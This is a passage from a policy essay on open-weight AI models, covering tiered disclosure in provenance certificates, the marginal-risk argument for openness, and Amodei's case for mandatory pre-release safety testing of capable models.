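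Charnock and colleagues describe similar problems with what developers tell outside evaluators. A full account of how a company selected its training data could help a competitor copy it, and details of a safety filter could help an attacker evade it. They suggest giving each person only what the job requires, through accounts that expire or in a reading room on the company's premises. A certificate could follow the same principle:

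| Information | Public | Buyer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, base model, signer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests | Names and dates | Scores | Full results |
| Other models used to write training data | Type only | Names | Names and shares |
| Suppliers and sources of private data | No | General description | Names |

Keeping the scores from the public stops people from using certificates to find the derivatives with the weakest safeguards. But any secrecy means that fewer people can catch a lie, and the buyer has to trust an auditor it may not have chosen. It would be wrong to hide the base model for the same reason, even if naming it embarrasses a company that claims to have built its own, because a buyer who doesn't know which base model was used can't act on a warning about it.

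### The case for open weights

Nvidia's letter makes the broadest recent case for open weights. They let a university or a hospital use an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task, keep its data on its own machines and avoid dependence on one provider. They also let many independent researchers look for flaws. The signatories think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience in July supports this view. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace", which is a fair argument for provenance certificates.

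An older proposal, from Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, is to judge open models by their marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time with search engines and existing models, and 2.1% of the time with a new model. Even if attackers use the new model every time, its release raises their success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open weights and prepare to act, but not to restrict them yet. Casper and colleagues cite both works for the benefits of openness, including wider research and less concentrated power.

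Similarly, the EU code exempts developers from its security rules for any model less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain very little by stealing such a model.

Small increases in risk can accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged when they tested gpt-oss. If ten successive models each add 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 63%. The 2024 advice was also based on the much weaker open-weight models of that time, so the measurements need repeating before anyone relies on the old conclusion.

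### The case for restriction

The best case for restriction doesn't call for a ban. In his July post, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones. He argued that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals, so banning them from using Chinese models would mainly protect companies like his from competition.

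He is concerned about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and he thinks open weights may add to the danger because nobody can recall them. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer probably varies by field. A software company can repair a security hole within days of finding it, so wide access to a good model may make computers safer. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well. We therefore can't conclude much about biology from good evidence about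 software, and Amodei is right that developers should test for each danger before release.

Testing every derivative would be impractical. People upload 180 to 210 new derivatives of Qwen a day, or roughly 70,000 a year. Most are harmless, and many come from models too weak to pose a serious risk. Officials could instead fine-tune each very capable base model as an attacker would, test it, and use the result to assess the original release.

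That still requires a developer willing to wait for the result. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since they threaten China too. Without a global agreement, American officials could keep a model that failed their tests off American platforms, but anyone could still download it from a Chinese one.
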